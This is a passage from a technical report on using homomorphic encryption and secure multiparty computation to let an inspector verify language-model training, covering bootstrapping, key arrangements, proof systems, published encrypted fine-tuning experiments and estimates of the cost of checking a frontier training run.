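A ciphertext at the lowest level can't be multiplied again until the computing party bootstraps it. The party first treats the ciphertext, whose modulus has shrunk to some small $q_0$, as if it had a large modulus. The ciphertext then decrypts to $m + e + q_0k$, where $k$ is an unknown polynomial with small integer coefficients. Removing $q_0k$ means taking a remainder, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the party usually approximates the remainder with a sine wave of period $q_0$, and the sine wave with a polynomial.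 It moves the coefficients into slots, evaluates the polynomial on them and moves the results back into coefficients.

Bootstrapping itself runs under encryption and uses levels. If a fresh ciphertext has $L$ levels and bootstrapping uses $K$, only $L - K$ remain for other computation. Lim and colleagues report that bootstrapping is often the main bottleneck in encrypted language models.

The best place to bootstrap is where there are few ciphertexts. In *ENSI* (2025), a design for running Llama-type models, normalizing a layer uses nine levels up to the end of the square-root step. By then each row of the layer's numbers has been reduced to a single value, so the number of bootstrappings needed at that point doesn't depend on the layer's width.

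### Functions that must become polynomials

A party that cannot read a number cannot branch on it or look it up in a table, so it has to replace each nonlinear function with a polynomial or an iteration made of additions and multiplications.

For the exponential in softmax, Lim and colleagues give

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{2^k}\right)^{2^k},$$

with $k$ equal to 7 or 8, which takes that many squarings and as many levels. The division in softmax can use Newton's method. To find $1/a$ from a first guess $x_0$, the computing party repeats $x_{i+1} = x_i(2 - ax_i)$. For $a = 4$ and a guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, and soon settles at 0.25. Starting at 0.6 gives −0.24, then −0.71, and the values run away. The guess has to lie between 0 and $2/a$, so somebody must know roughly how large $a$ will be before the computation starts. Each round takes two levels. Ten rounds, CrypTen's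 default under MPC, would take 20. The inverse square root in layer normalization uses a similar iteration and has the same problem with its starting point.

Comparisons are the hardest operations to approximate with polynomials, because the sign function jumps at zero and polynomials are smooth. One approach is to apply $(3x - x^3)/2$ repeatedly, which pushes numbers between −1 and 1 towards whichever end is nearer. Starting at 0.1, it takes eight rounds and 16 levels to reach 0.998, and a number closer to zero needs more rounds. Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest score, which takes comparisons to find. CKKS systems avoid those comparisons by subtracting a constant or an estimate of the maximum instead.

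Some systems replace functions that are hard to compute under encryption with simpler ones, then retrain the model. That is reasonable for a company selling private inference, but an inspector would be testing a different model from the developer's. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 20% of the systems it surveyed run standard, unmodified models with the whole prompt encrypted. Even a close approximation will not reproduce the developer's weights bit for bit, so anyone rechecking a training step with CKKS needs an agreed tolerance for the difference.

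### Why training is harder than inference

The kind of encrypted inference that needs the least computation encrypts the text but not the weights, so multiplying by a weight doesn't require key switching. Training on encrypted text loses this advantage after one step. The gradient $g$ depends on the text and is therefore encrypted, and so are the new weights $w - \eta g$. From the second step on, every product with a weight multiplies two ciphertexts.

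Each training step also uses up levels. Suppose a model is the dot product $z = w \cdot x$, with target $y$ and loss $(z-y)^2/2$, so its gradient is $(z-y)x$. Computing $z$ takes one level, and multiplying $z - y$ by $\eta x$ takes another, so the new weights have two fewer levels left than the old ones. With ten levels, this model can train for five steps before its weights need bootstrapping. A language model with dozens of layers must bootstrap many times within a single step.

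The backward pass adds multiplications by the derivative of every activation function. In the neuron above, the derivative is $0.8z + 0.5$, so the computing party has to keep the encrypted $z$ from the forward pass. It also needs the weight matrices in transposed order, which requires further rotations or a second packed copy. Storing these ciphertexts takes a lot of memory. Each ciphertext contains two polynomials, and *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of one polynomial at 100 to 600 kilobytes. An unencrypted vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 16 kilobytes.

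Adam's running averages are encrypted as well. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ as Xie and colleagues did under MPC would take 41 comparisons per entry, and under CKKS each comparison would require evaluating a long polynomial. Encryption error can also corrupt $v$. If a weight's gradients are around 0.0001, its $v$ settles around $10^{-8}$, and an error of $10^{-7}$ would be ten times as large and could even make $v$ negative. Scaling the gradients up helps with the small ones but may push the large ones outside the range in which the polynomials are accurate.

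For the model with $10^{12}$ weights in the earlier example, the weights and Adam's two averages would fill about 92 million ciphertexts, even with $N = 2^{16}$ and every slot in use. The computing party would have to bootstrap all of them every few steps.

### Who holds the key

The choice of key holder decides which party does the work, whether the weights are encrypted, and who sees the result first.

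| Key | Who computes | Weights | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's | Developer | In the clear | Capability scores and loss on the inspector's secret text |
| Developer's | Inspector | Encrypted | Rechecking a training step, matching encrypted fingerprints against the inspector's list |
| Split between them | Either or both | Encrypted | Small checks where both have secrets and neither should see the result alone |

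With the inspector's key, the developer's weights never leave its building, but the returned ciphertext can still leak something about them because its error depends on the computation and the inspector sees that error on decryption. The developer's standard defence is to add enough fresh noise to hide the error, which loses some precision. CKKS complicates the security proof. *Provably Secure Approximate Computation Protocols from CKKS* reports that a protocol with independent errors from each party meets only a relaxed definition of security when both parties have private inputs, as they do here.

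*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) shows that in common configurations a malicious computing party can recover the key by watching whether the key holder accepts or rejects each result. A developer who recovered the inspector's key this way could read the secret test. The inspector should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and withhold its verdicts until all of them are finished.

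If the data is encrypted under the developer's key, the inspector can run the computation itself and know that it used the agreed function, but it needs the developer to decrypt the result. Suppose the inspector has recomputed a training step and holds an encryption of $d$, the difference between a recomputed weight and the one in the developer's record. It can choose secret random numbers $r$ and $\rho$ and ask the developer to decrypt $r + \rho d$. If $d$ is close to zero, the decrypted value is close to $r$, and the developer returns it. If $d$ is large, the developer would have to guess $\rho$ to work out $r$, the reply the inspector expects.

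The developer cannot tell what it is decrypting, so a dishonest inspector could mask a weight instead of the difference, then recover the weight by subtracting the mask from the reply. The developer therefore needs evidence that the inspector ran only the agreed function.

Splitting the key, known as threshold decryption, removes this danger. The developer holds $s_1$, the inspector holds $s_2$, and the key is $s = s_1 + s_2$. Since

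$$b - as = b - as_1 - as_2,$$

each party can compute its own part of the decryption, and only the two parts together reveal the answer. Each adds noise to its part, because the other could otherwise solve for its half of the key. The developer can refuse to decrypt anything except the result of the agreed computation. But either party could alter its part, as with an MPC share, so both need to prove that they decrypted honestly. The rule for abandoned runs has to cover this step too.

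### Proving that the agreed function ran

Encryption provides only secrecy, so a developer with the inspector's public key could encrypt a loss of 2.5 and send it back without running any model. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) point out in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that virtually all schemes and applications assume the server follows the protocol.

The simplest remedy is to do the computation twice. Operations on ciphertexts are exact integer arithmetic with no random choices, so two parties who start from the same ciphertexts and keys should end with identical ciphertexts. If all the secret inputs are encrypted under a split key, the inspector can rerun all of the developer's computation, or randomly chosen parts of it, and compare the results. The inspector can't do this when the developer computes with unencrypted weights, since the inspector doesn't have them.

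Homomorphic authenticators hide test values among the encrypted data. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, VERITAS. In one version, the client fills some slots with copies of its message and others with secret challenge values whose correct results it already knows. After decryption, the client checks that the challenges gave those results and that the copies all agree. The extra computation was less than three times that of the encrypted baseline. But *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon and Jang, 2025) showed that a server can forge results for both of VERITAS's encodings with certainty when the encryption is fully homomorphic. Even without this attack, the method would be poorly suited to testing hidden weights, because an inspector without the weights cannot work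 out the correct results for its challenges.

A cheaper check adds up the rows of a matrix. Santriaji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DataSeal*, give this example, in which the bottom row of the left-hand matrix is the sum of the two above it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&5\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8&3\\7&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}31&11\\43&13\\74&24\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row of the product must also be the sum of the rows above it. The system makes the checksum depend on a secret, so that a server cannot adjust it to match an altered result, and the check's relative overhead falls as the matrices grow. However, a plain checksum like the one above holds whatever the second matrix contains, so a developer who substituted a weaker model's weights would still pass.

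Catching a substitution takes a proof that covers the whole computation and ties it to committed weights. Proof systems usually work with numbers modulo a large prime, while CKKS works with huge polynomials and rounds them constantly, so the two fit together badly. In Santriaji and colleagues' tests, one proof-based system made the server about 600 times slower. Later systems have improved on this in different ways:

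- Cascudo and colleagues prove the CKKS operations themselves. Their largest test was a network with two hidden layers that classified 4,096 samples at once using 192 ciphertext multiplications.
- Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues (2026), in *Northstar*, prove bootstrapping in TFHE, a scheme that works on individual bits or small integers.
- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lasagne*, and Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Laminate*, have the server produce the proof under encryption, using schemes for exact integers called BGV and BFV.

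| System | Largest computation | Cost of proving | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascudo and colleagues | 192 CKKS multiplications | About 6 minutes on one thread for the main part | About 160 MB for the part describing the circuit |
| Yeoh and colleagues | One TFHE bootstrapping | 7.3 seconds, about 100 times the 71 milliseconds of the operation itself | 0.84 MB |
| Zhang and colleagues | $2^{20}$ additions and multiplications | 6 to 12 minutes on one core | 30 MB |
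| Peshawaria and colleagues | $2^{34}$ additions and multiplications | 21 to 33 times the encrypted computation alone | 52 to 54 MB |

Proving times have fallen quickly. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, the 2025 paper that Cascudo and colleagues built on, led to an estimate of 25 seconds per multiplication on 48 threads, or 80 minutes for the network in the table. An early system for TFHE took 25 minutes to prove the bootstrapping that now takes seven seconds.

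None of these systems is ready for inspecting a language model, though. The CKKS network uses squaring as its activation function and never bootstraps. Cascudo and colleagues estimated part of the proving overhead and did not implement the full verifier. Hiding a server's private model from the verifier would require a zero-knowledge version. They expect standard techniques to provide this but have not built it.

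Laminate has handled by far the largest computation, at $2^{34}$ operations, but that is less than a hundredth of what a model with $10^{12}$ weights needs to process one token. Cascudo and colleagues argue that proving under encryption cannot work with CKKS, because the proofs rely on exact algebra and CKKS uses approximate numbers. An inspector would have to convert the model to integers first. These protocols are also new enough that they may still contain serious mistakes. In May 2026 Peshawaria and colleagues corrected a flaw that had allowed false proofs, and the correction made the proofs larger.

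Trusted hardware can replace the proof. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Real World Crypto, 2025) presents Argos, in which a trusted chip certifies the program while all secrets stay encrypted, so leaks from the processor disclose nothing useful. In an inspection, this protects the weights only if they are encrypted too, so Argos is better suited to a split key than to a developer who computes on unencrypted weights.

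## The models trained so far and what they cost

Researchers have used MPC to train image classifiers from scratch. The language model experiments described below all start with a model already trained without cryptographic protection, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Most of these experiments change only a small part of the model.

### Early systems

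SecureML (2017) trained linear models and small neural networks between two servers. SecureNN (2019) and Falcon (2021) extended this to convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images, by adding a third party. Falcon also offers malicious security if most parties are honest. CrypTen (2021) packaged the methods as a general machine-learning framework, and CryptGPU (2021), Piranha (2022) and Orca (2024) ran the computation on graphics processors (GPUs).

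Xie and colleagues say that general frameworks like these have mostly trained image classifiers and can't fine-tune a pretrained language model without further work. The difficulty is the range of the numbers. CrypTen's default inverse square root is accurate only between about 0.1 and 100, but some of the values RoBERTa-large normalizes are above that range, and nearly all of Adam's running averages of squared gradients are below it. On one task, 91% of those averages were below $2^{-16}$, the smallest positive number their fixed-point format can hold. Xie and colleagues solved this by multiplying the gradients by $2^{13}$ before the update, where the factor cancels because it appears in both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$.

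### Fine-tuning under MPC

Xie and colleagues say VeilTune is, to their knowledge, the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with the backward pass entirely in MPC. They trained the adapter on four classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. The film-review task has two classes, so its training set is 32 sentences, which fit in a single batch.

| Task | Average tokens per text | GB per step | TB per run | Hours, fast network | Hours, slow network | Accuracy under MPC | Accuracy in the clear |
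|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 | 25.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| News topics | 56 | 71.5 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 68.1 | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 68 | 114.2 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 68.4 | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 136.9 | 20.5 | 11.8 | 126.2 | 90.3% | 92.0% |

The fast network ran at 3 gigabits per second and the slow one at 200 megabits. Each party had one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU. A run took 150 steps, or 100 for the sentence-implication task. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of plain training, although the protocol cancelled about half of the steps on Yelp because of truncation failures. These runs are too short to show whether small errors would build up over the many thousands of steps in a normal training run.

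*SecP-Tuning* needs no backward pass. It trains a prompt, a set of 50 vectors placed before the text. The data owner proposes 20 candidate prompts at a time, and two servers run the secret-shared model on each. The data owner then decodes the outputs, computes the losses in the clear and uses them to choose the next candidates. On film reviews this took 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB and reached 88.1% accuracy, slightly better than VeilTune. It did worse than VeilTune on the other three tasks, and on sentence implication it scored 53.0%, close to guessing.

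Training without a backward pass can require more traffic than training with one. In VeilTune, the backward pass adds only about a seventh to the traffic of the forward pass, and training without it takes many more steps. Xie and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from two forward passes. It needed 929 steps to come within a point of its final accuracy, compared with 58 for Adam, and would need about 24 times as much traffic as Adam.

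*SecP-Tuning* also reports that updating every weight of RoBERTa-large under MPC took 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB on film reviews. VeilTune is 26 times faster, but much of the difference comes from running fewer steps. The full fine-tuning run would stop only after 1,000 steps without improvement, so it presumably ran for at least 1,000 steps, compared with VeilTune's 150. If so, each step took at most about four minutes and 67 GB, compared with one minute and 25.9 GB for VeilTune's adapter.

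The 85.4% accuracy reported for full fine-tuning probably comes from training in the clear. *SecP-Tuning* used CrypTen's default operators, and when Xie and colleagues put those operators into their own training step, the error in the gradient grew to about 800 million times the gradient itself, which is too large for a model to learn from.

The time and traffic needed for a single full fine-tuning step are also uncertain. For inputs of 512 tokens, *SecP-Tuning* reports 971 GB of traffic in 2,372 seconds at 200 megabits per second, but a link of that speed can carry only about 59 GB in each direction in that time. The figures would roughly agree if the traffic were in gigabits, making it about 121 GB. It is also possible that the speed limit on the simulated network didn't work properly. On the fast network, the times for the three stages of the step add up to 792 seconds, but the paper gives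 a total of 652. An inspection plan based on these figures would need to allow for an eightfold error in the traffic.

### Copying a model from values opened during training

VeilTune reveals nothing until training ends, and then only the adapter's provider sees the result. Earlier protocols reveal some values at every step. *SecP-Tuning* gives the data owner the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible answer. SAP reveals hidden representations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Xie and colleagues showed that the data owner can use either kind of value to copy the adapter.

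In the attack, the data owner sets up an adapter of the same shape, runs it on the same texts, and adjusts its weights until the outputs match the values that the protocol opened. Xie and colleagues found that a copy made using hidden representations from a single batch of 32 film reviews gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of new texts.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because film reviews are an easy task. A model that the data owner trained alone on its own 32 examples agreed with the original 90.6% of the time. Sentence implication is a better test, because the data owner's own model agreed at most 72.4% of the time on it. A copy made from one step's hidden representations agreed 93.0% of the time, and one made from *SecP-Tuning*'s logits agreed 82.9% of the time. To get the result with logits, the attacker added 512 public sentences to its batch, which semi-honest security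 allows because a party may choose its own inputs.

An inspector who supplies secret test texts would be in the same position as the data owner. The parties should therefore reveal only the agreed result, such as an average loss, not the model's output on each text. The experiment doesn't show that an inspector could copy a frontier model this way, because the attacker already had the whole base model and only needed to find the adapter's 131,000 weights.

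### Fine-tuning on encrypted text

In the HE experiments, a client encrypts its training texts and sends them to a server that holds the base model unencrypted. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* with a small model in the style of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their model's two layers had about 12 million weights in total.

They used the same kind of adapter as VeilTune. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ alongside it, so that the layer computes

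$$X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B.$$

This suits HE well. $W$ never changes, so the server can keep it unencrypted, and only the small products with $A$ and $B$ involve two ciphertexts. Multiplying two full-sized encrypted matrices took 1.26 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds when one was unencrypted.

They also replaced softmax with a Gaussian function of the distance between each pair of tokens, which avoids computing a maximum or dividing. This cut the time for that part of a layer from 9.0 to 1.4 seconds.

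With adapters and without softmax, one forward and backward pass on a 128-token text, including the optimizer step, took 61 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. Full fine-tuning with softmax took 424 seconds, including 253 for the optimizer. Full fine-tuning updates 368 ciphertexts of weights, compared with 15 for the adapter version. One pass through the largest dataset took 202 hours on eight GPUs.

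Changing the model lowered accuracy more than encrypting the data did. Averaged over six tasks, the ordinary model scored 0.707, while the redesigned model scored 0.677 without encryption and 0.662 with it. The true effect of encryption may be smaller, because the unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs.

*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same basic design but changed how the server packs and processes the ciphertexts. It needs fewer rotations because it puts numbers from 16 texts into the same ciphertexts. It also computes activation functions as part of bootstrapping, so they require almost no extra computation. A batch of 16 texts took 651 seconds, 407 of them spent on bootstrapping, on an Nvidia H200, a much more powerful GPU than the RTX 4090. Over three tasks, the version with Gaussian attention scored an average of 0.746 with encryption and 0.750 without it.

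A third project used a much larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), from the encryption company Zama, describes a method that avoids bootstrapping by sending data back and forth between a client and a server. At each layer, the client encrypts its current values and the server multiplies them by the base weights. The client decrypts the result, adds its adapter's contribution, applies the non-linear functions to the unencrypted values and encrypts the output for the next layer. The encrypted values are only four to five times as large as the 8-bit or 12-bit numbers they hold.

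One training step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds (nearly an hour) on a laptop GPU. The loss with encryption closely followed the loss without it, but the comparison covered only five steps. To show that training converges, Frery and colleagues ran 2,500 steps without encryption. Running that many steps with encryption on the same laptop would take about 100 days, even with only 16 tokens per step.

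This protocol works only with public base weights, because the client knows each input $x$ and learns the product $Wx$. If $W$ has 2,048 columns, the client can solve for it from 2,048 linearly independent inputs and their products, apart from rounding errors. A developer with secret weights therefore could not offer this protocol to an inspector.

Another option is split learning, where the client keeps the first and last layers of a model and a server runs the layers in between. Several systems encrypt the values passed between client and server, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, consider this still too impractical to use at scale for large language models. They were proposing an alternative with less overhead and no encryption, so they had some reason to stress the overhead of encryption, but the times above support their view.

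### The results side by side

| Experiment | Year | Model | What the parties trained | Parties and threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 2026 | RoBERTa-large, about 300 million weights in its layers, public | Adapter, 131,000 weights | Two and a dealer, semi-honest |
| *SecP-Tuning* | 2025 | RoBERTa-large, secret | Prompt of 50 vectors | Data owner, two servers and a dealer, semi-honest |
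| Full fine-tuning in *SecP-Tuning* | 2025 | RoBERTa-large, secret | All weights | Two and a dealer, semi-honest |
| Rho and colleagues | 2024 | Two-layer BERT type, about 12 million weights in its layers, held by the server | Adapter and output layers | Client and server, semi-honest |
| Zhang and colleagues, FELID | 2026 | Two-layer BERT type, about 14 million weights in its layers, held by the server | Adapter and output layers | Client and server, semi-honest |
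| Frery and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3.2-1B, about 1 billion weights, public | Adapter | Client and server, semi-honest |

The MPC results below are for film reviews on the fast network.

| Experiment | Hardware | Time | Traffic | Result under protection | Result in the clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One A100 per party | 2.5 hours a run | 3.9 TB | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| *SecP-Tuning* | Three servers, one A100 each | 8.8 hours a run | 14.2 TB | 88.1% | 89.6% with ordinary attention |
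| Full fine-tuning in *SecP-Tuning* | Three servers, one A100 each | 65.9 hours a run | 67.4 TB | Doubtful | 85.4% |
| Rho and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 61 seconds a text | Encrypted inputs and results | 0.662 average | 0.677 average |
| Zhang and colleagues, FELID | H200 | 651 seconds for 16 texts | Encrypted inputs and results | 0.746 average | 0.750 average |
| Frery and colleagues | RTX 4060 laptop GPU | 3,458 seconds for 16 tokens | Encrypted values at every layer | Matching loss for five steps | 2,500 steps converged |

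### Why the slowdowns are hard to compare

Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues say FELID is eight times faster than the method of Rho and colleagues. They ran both on their own H200 with the same open-source encryption library, and FELID took 41 seconds per text while the older method took 327. Because the hardware and library were the same, the factor of eight measures the improvement in the algorithm. But Rho and colleagues had reported 61 seconds on a weaker GPU with a proprietary library, and FELID is only 1.5 times faster than that. This smaller speedup is closer to what a user would notice, though it includes the benefit of a better GPU.

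Reported MPC times usually leave out preprocessing. The 2.5 hours for VeilTune exclude the time spent generating the dealer's random material, which comes to about 1 TB for the whole run. If the parties generated this material themselves by oblivious transfer, they would exchange about 9 TB on top of the current 3.9 TB, based on the earlier estimate of 60 GB a step.

The overhead also depends on how much of the model runs under protection. In VeilTune, the data owner runs the first 16 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers without protection, and in the two BERT experiments the client does the same with the first stage, which turns tokens into vectors. These shortcuts are possible because the data owner is allowed to know that part of the model. An inspector could run the first layers of a frontier developer's model this way only if the developer shared their weights.

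Tests on short inputs understate how much computation and traffic attention needs, because attention compares every token in a text with every other. In VeilTune, moving from film reviews to Yelp reviews, which are about six times as long on average, raised softmax traffic tenfold, from 3.1 to 30.4 GB a step, but GELU traffic only fivefold. In *SecP-Tuning*'s full fine-tuning at 512 tokens, softmax took 75% of the time. Training texts for frontier models are often thousands of tokens long, so estimates of time and traffic per token based on film reviews would be far too low.

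### Slowdowns on a stated baseline

Calculating a slowdown requires knowing how long the same work takes on unprotected data, and none of these papers reports that time for its training step. Counting operations gives an estimate. When the base weights are frozen, each weight takes part in about four operations per token, two in the forward pass and two to carry the gradient back. The usual figure of six includes two more for computing each weight's own gradient.

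Frery and colleagues provide the best data for this, because they measured their laptop GPU's speed on ordinary matrix products. Their integer code ran at 800 billion operations per second, about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's standard library, so the plain speed is about 3.2 trillion. The step needs about

$$4 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 6.4 \times 10^{10}$$

operations, which would take 0.02 seconds in the clear. Under encryption it took 3,458 seconds, a slowdown of about 170,000.

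For the other two systems in the table below, the plain speed is assumed to be 40% of Nvidia's stated peak for 16-bit arithmetic on each GPU. The total includes only the layers that ran under protection.

| Experiment | Operations in one step | Assumed plain speed per second | Plain time | Protected time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, film reviews, fast network | $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.8 milliseconds | 60 seconds | 34,000 |
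| Frery and colleagues | $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 20 milliseconds | 3,458 seconds | 170,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, FELID | $1.2 \times 10^{11}$ | $4 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.3 milliseconds | 651 seconds | 2.2 million |

The first and last rows probably overstate the slowdown for models this small, because a GPU takes several milliseconds to start the many separate operations in a training step, however little arithmetic they involve. If the plain step took 10 milliseconds, the slowdowns would be about 6,000 for VeilTune and 65,000 for FELID. The rows' higher figures are a better guide to large models, which keep a GPU busy. On the slow network, VeilTune's slowdown would be 11 times greater.

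### Malicious security and pretraining

All six experiments in the tables assume semi-honest parties, which isn't enough for an inspection. *SecP-Tuning* says the malicious model is more realistic but has significantly higher overhead. A party that breaks the protocol's rules could spoil the result, and it might not be caught. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) deals with such undetected attacks on training under semi-honest protocols.

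Falcon shows that smaller networks can be trained with malicious security, but it requires at least two of its three parties to be honest. A maliciously secure version of VeilTune would also need a different truncation method, for the reason given earlier. If it took 2 to 10 times as long to run, in line with the earlier estimates for other protocols, the 2.5-hour run on film reviews would take 5 to 25 hours.

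None of these experiments pretrained a language model from scratch, and probably no one has done so at a useful size under either technique. Even fine-tuning with the backward pass entirely in MPC was new in 2026, when Xie and colleagues did it. Frery and colleagues list earlier work that trained logistic regression models and small neural networks under HE without interaction, most of it using numbers reduced to 6 to 8 bits. They think fully encrypted training currently takes too much computation for large language models.

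## The distance to a frontier training run

VeilTune's run on film reviews took about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations under protection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That is more than ten trillion times as many. Newer models have probably taken more.

MPC traffic depends on a model's design as well as its FLOP, and xAI has not published Grok 4's design. Meta did publish the design of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP:

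| Feature | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion |
| Layers | 126 |
| Activations per token in each layer | 53,248 |
| Attention heads in each layer | 128 |
| Tokens in a training sequence, for most of the run | 8,192 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | Up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs |
| Chip time | 30.8 million GPU-hours, or 78 days on all 16,384 |

An activation here is a number that passes through a function such as GELU. Each attention head also computes a score for every pair of tokens it compares, then applies softmax to the scores. Activations and scores account for most of the traffic in VeilTune, so they are the quantities to count.

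### Traffic per token

Scaling VeilTune's traffic in proportion to FLOP would give about $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ bytes for Llama. This is several times too high, because doubling a model's width roughly quadruples the work in its matrix products but only doubles the number of activations.

The traffic per GELU activation is fairly steady, at 0.85 to 0.97 kilobytes on all four tasks. This is Xie and colleagues' GELU traffic divided by the number of activations. They ran GELU on 4,096 numbers per token in seven layers, and in the eighth only at the one position per text that the classifier reads.

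The traffic per attention score is harder to work out. If every text had the average length for its task, it would range from 0.85 kilobytes on Yelp to 3 kilobytes on film reviews. Padding probably explains this spread. Softmax took the same 30.4 GB of traffic on Yelp and on sentence implication, although the texts average 100 tokens on Yelp and 68 on sentence implication. Both tasks had a limit of 128 tokens, so the protocol probably padded every text to that length before computing attention. If so, each score takes 0.52 kilobytes in both tasks, which is close to the expected traffic for an 88-byte comparison and a dozen 32-byte multiplications, counting both directions.

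A token in Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens, about 4,096 of them on average. The forward pass for one token therefore takes

$$126 \times 53{,}248 \times 0.9 \text{ kB} \approx 6 \text{ GB}$$

for activations and

$$126 \times 128 \times 4{,}096 \times 0.52 \text{ kB} \approx 34 \text{ GB}$$

for attention scores. The backward pass adds about a seventh, as in VeilTune, which brings the total to 46 GB per token. For 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ bytes per party.

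This leaves out some smaller items. Products with secret weights would add about half a gigabyte per token. Running Adam at 25 kilobytes per weight would take 10 petabytes per step. But Meta's run had only about 1.2 million steps, each covering up to 16 million tokens, so the optimizer would add less than 2% to the total.

Sequence length could matter more. Meta used progressively longer sequences, up to 131,072 tokens, for roughly the last 800 billion training tokens, which could add as much as two thirds. But Meta prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, so parties willing to reveal where documents begin could skip the attention scores between documents.

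### From bytes to years

VeilTune's traffic figures must count both the data a party sends and the data it receives, because the slow link could not have carried 25.9 GB in one direction in the time the step took. Each party in the Llama calculation would therefore send about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ bytes.

Suppose the inspector builds its own cluster of 16,384 GPUs next to the developer's and connects each GPU to one of the developer's by a dedicated link of 400 gigabits per second. Together the links carry $8.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes per second in each direction, so sending all the data takes 14 years, 65 times as long as the original run. VeilTune's slowdown was much larger, at 34,000 times, mostly because its fast network ran at only 3 gigabits per second.

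The 14 years also assume semi-honest parties, a dealer who supplies the triples, links that always run at full speed, and the same traffic for Llama's activation function, SiLU, as for GELU. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Bytes per party | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 14 years |
| Sequences of 1,024 tokens | $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.6 years |
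| Sequences of 131,072 tokens throughout | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 190 years |
| 3 kB per attention score | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 70 years |
| No dealer, triples by oblivious transfer | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 46 years |
| Malicious security, at 2 to 10 times the running time | Not estimated | 28 to 140 years |
| 10 terabits per second between the clusters in total | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 9,100 years |

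The answer depends most on the capacity of the connection. Ten terabits per second would be very fast for a connection between two sites, but it is less than a six-hundredth of the combined capacity of 16,384 dedicated links. Sequence length has the largest effect of any assumption about the model.

More bandwidth would help only up to a point. VeilTune needs about 150 rounds of messages per layer, so a 126-layer model would need about 19,000 rounds per training step. With the 0.8-millisecond round trip of VeilTune's fast network, waiting for messages would take about 200 days over the whole run, even with unlimited bandwidth. Over a long-distance link with a 40-millisecond round trip, the waiting would take 28 years.

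The matrix arithmetic would also take about 36 times as long as in the original run, or nearly 8 years. GPUs for AI have fast circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but not for the 64-bit integers that MPC uses. A party can split each integer into eight 8-bit pieces, but multiplying two integers then takes 36 8-bit multiplications. Beaver's method doubles the work, because each party must compute two matrix products for each one in the model. An H100 offsets this doubling by handling 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. The dealer would need a large cluster too, because it has to multiply random matrices of the same sizes as the model's.

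Scaling the Llama figure up by FLOP gives about $10^{25}$ bytes for Grok 4, which would take 180 years to send over the same links. This is only a rough guess, since a bigger developer would have more chips and links, but newer models also tend to train on longer sequences.

### The same run under homomorphic encryption

The most useful published figure for HE's slowdown comes from inference, which Al Badawi and colleagues found to be roughly four orders of magnitude slower when encrypted. If training were 10,000 times slower, a 100-day run would take a million days, or about 2,700 years, on the same hardware.

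Training would be slower than this because the weights are encrypted and it adds a backward pass and an optimizer. With FELID's estimated slowdown of 2.2 million times, the same 100 days would become about 600,000 years. Even the lower estimate of 65,000 times gives about 18,000 years.

### The case against checking a whole run

Several researchers have concluded that these methods cannot be used to train or check large models. Their argument depends on four premises:

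1. To check the whole run, the parties must do all of its arithmetic under protection.
2. Protection makes that arithmetic many times slower or more expensive.
3. Developers and governments will not pay many times the cost of a run to inspect it.
4. The overhead will not fall far enough, soon enough, to change this.

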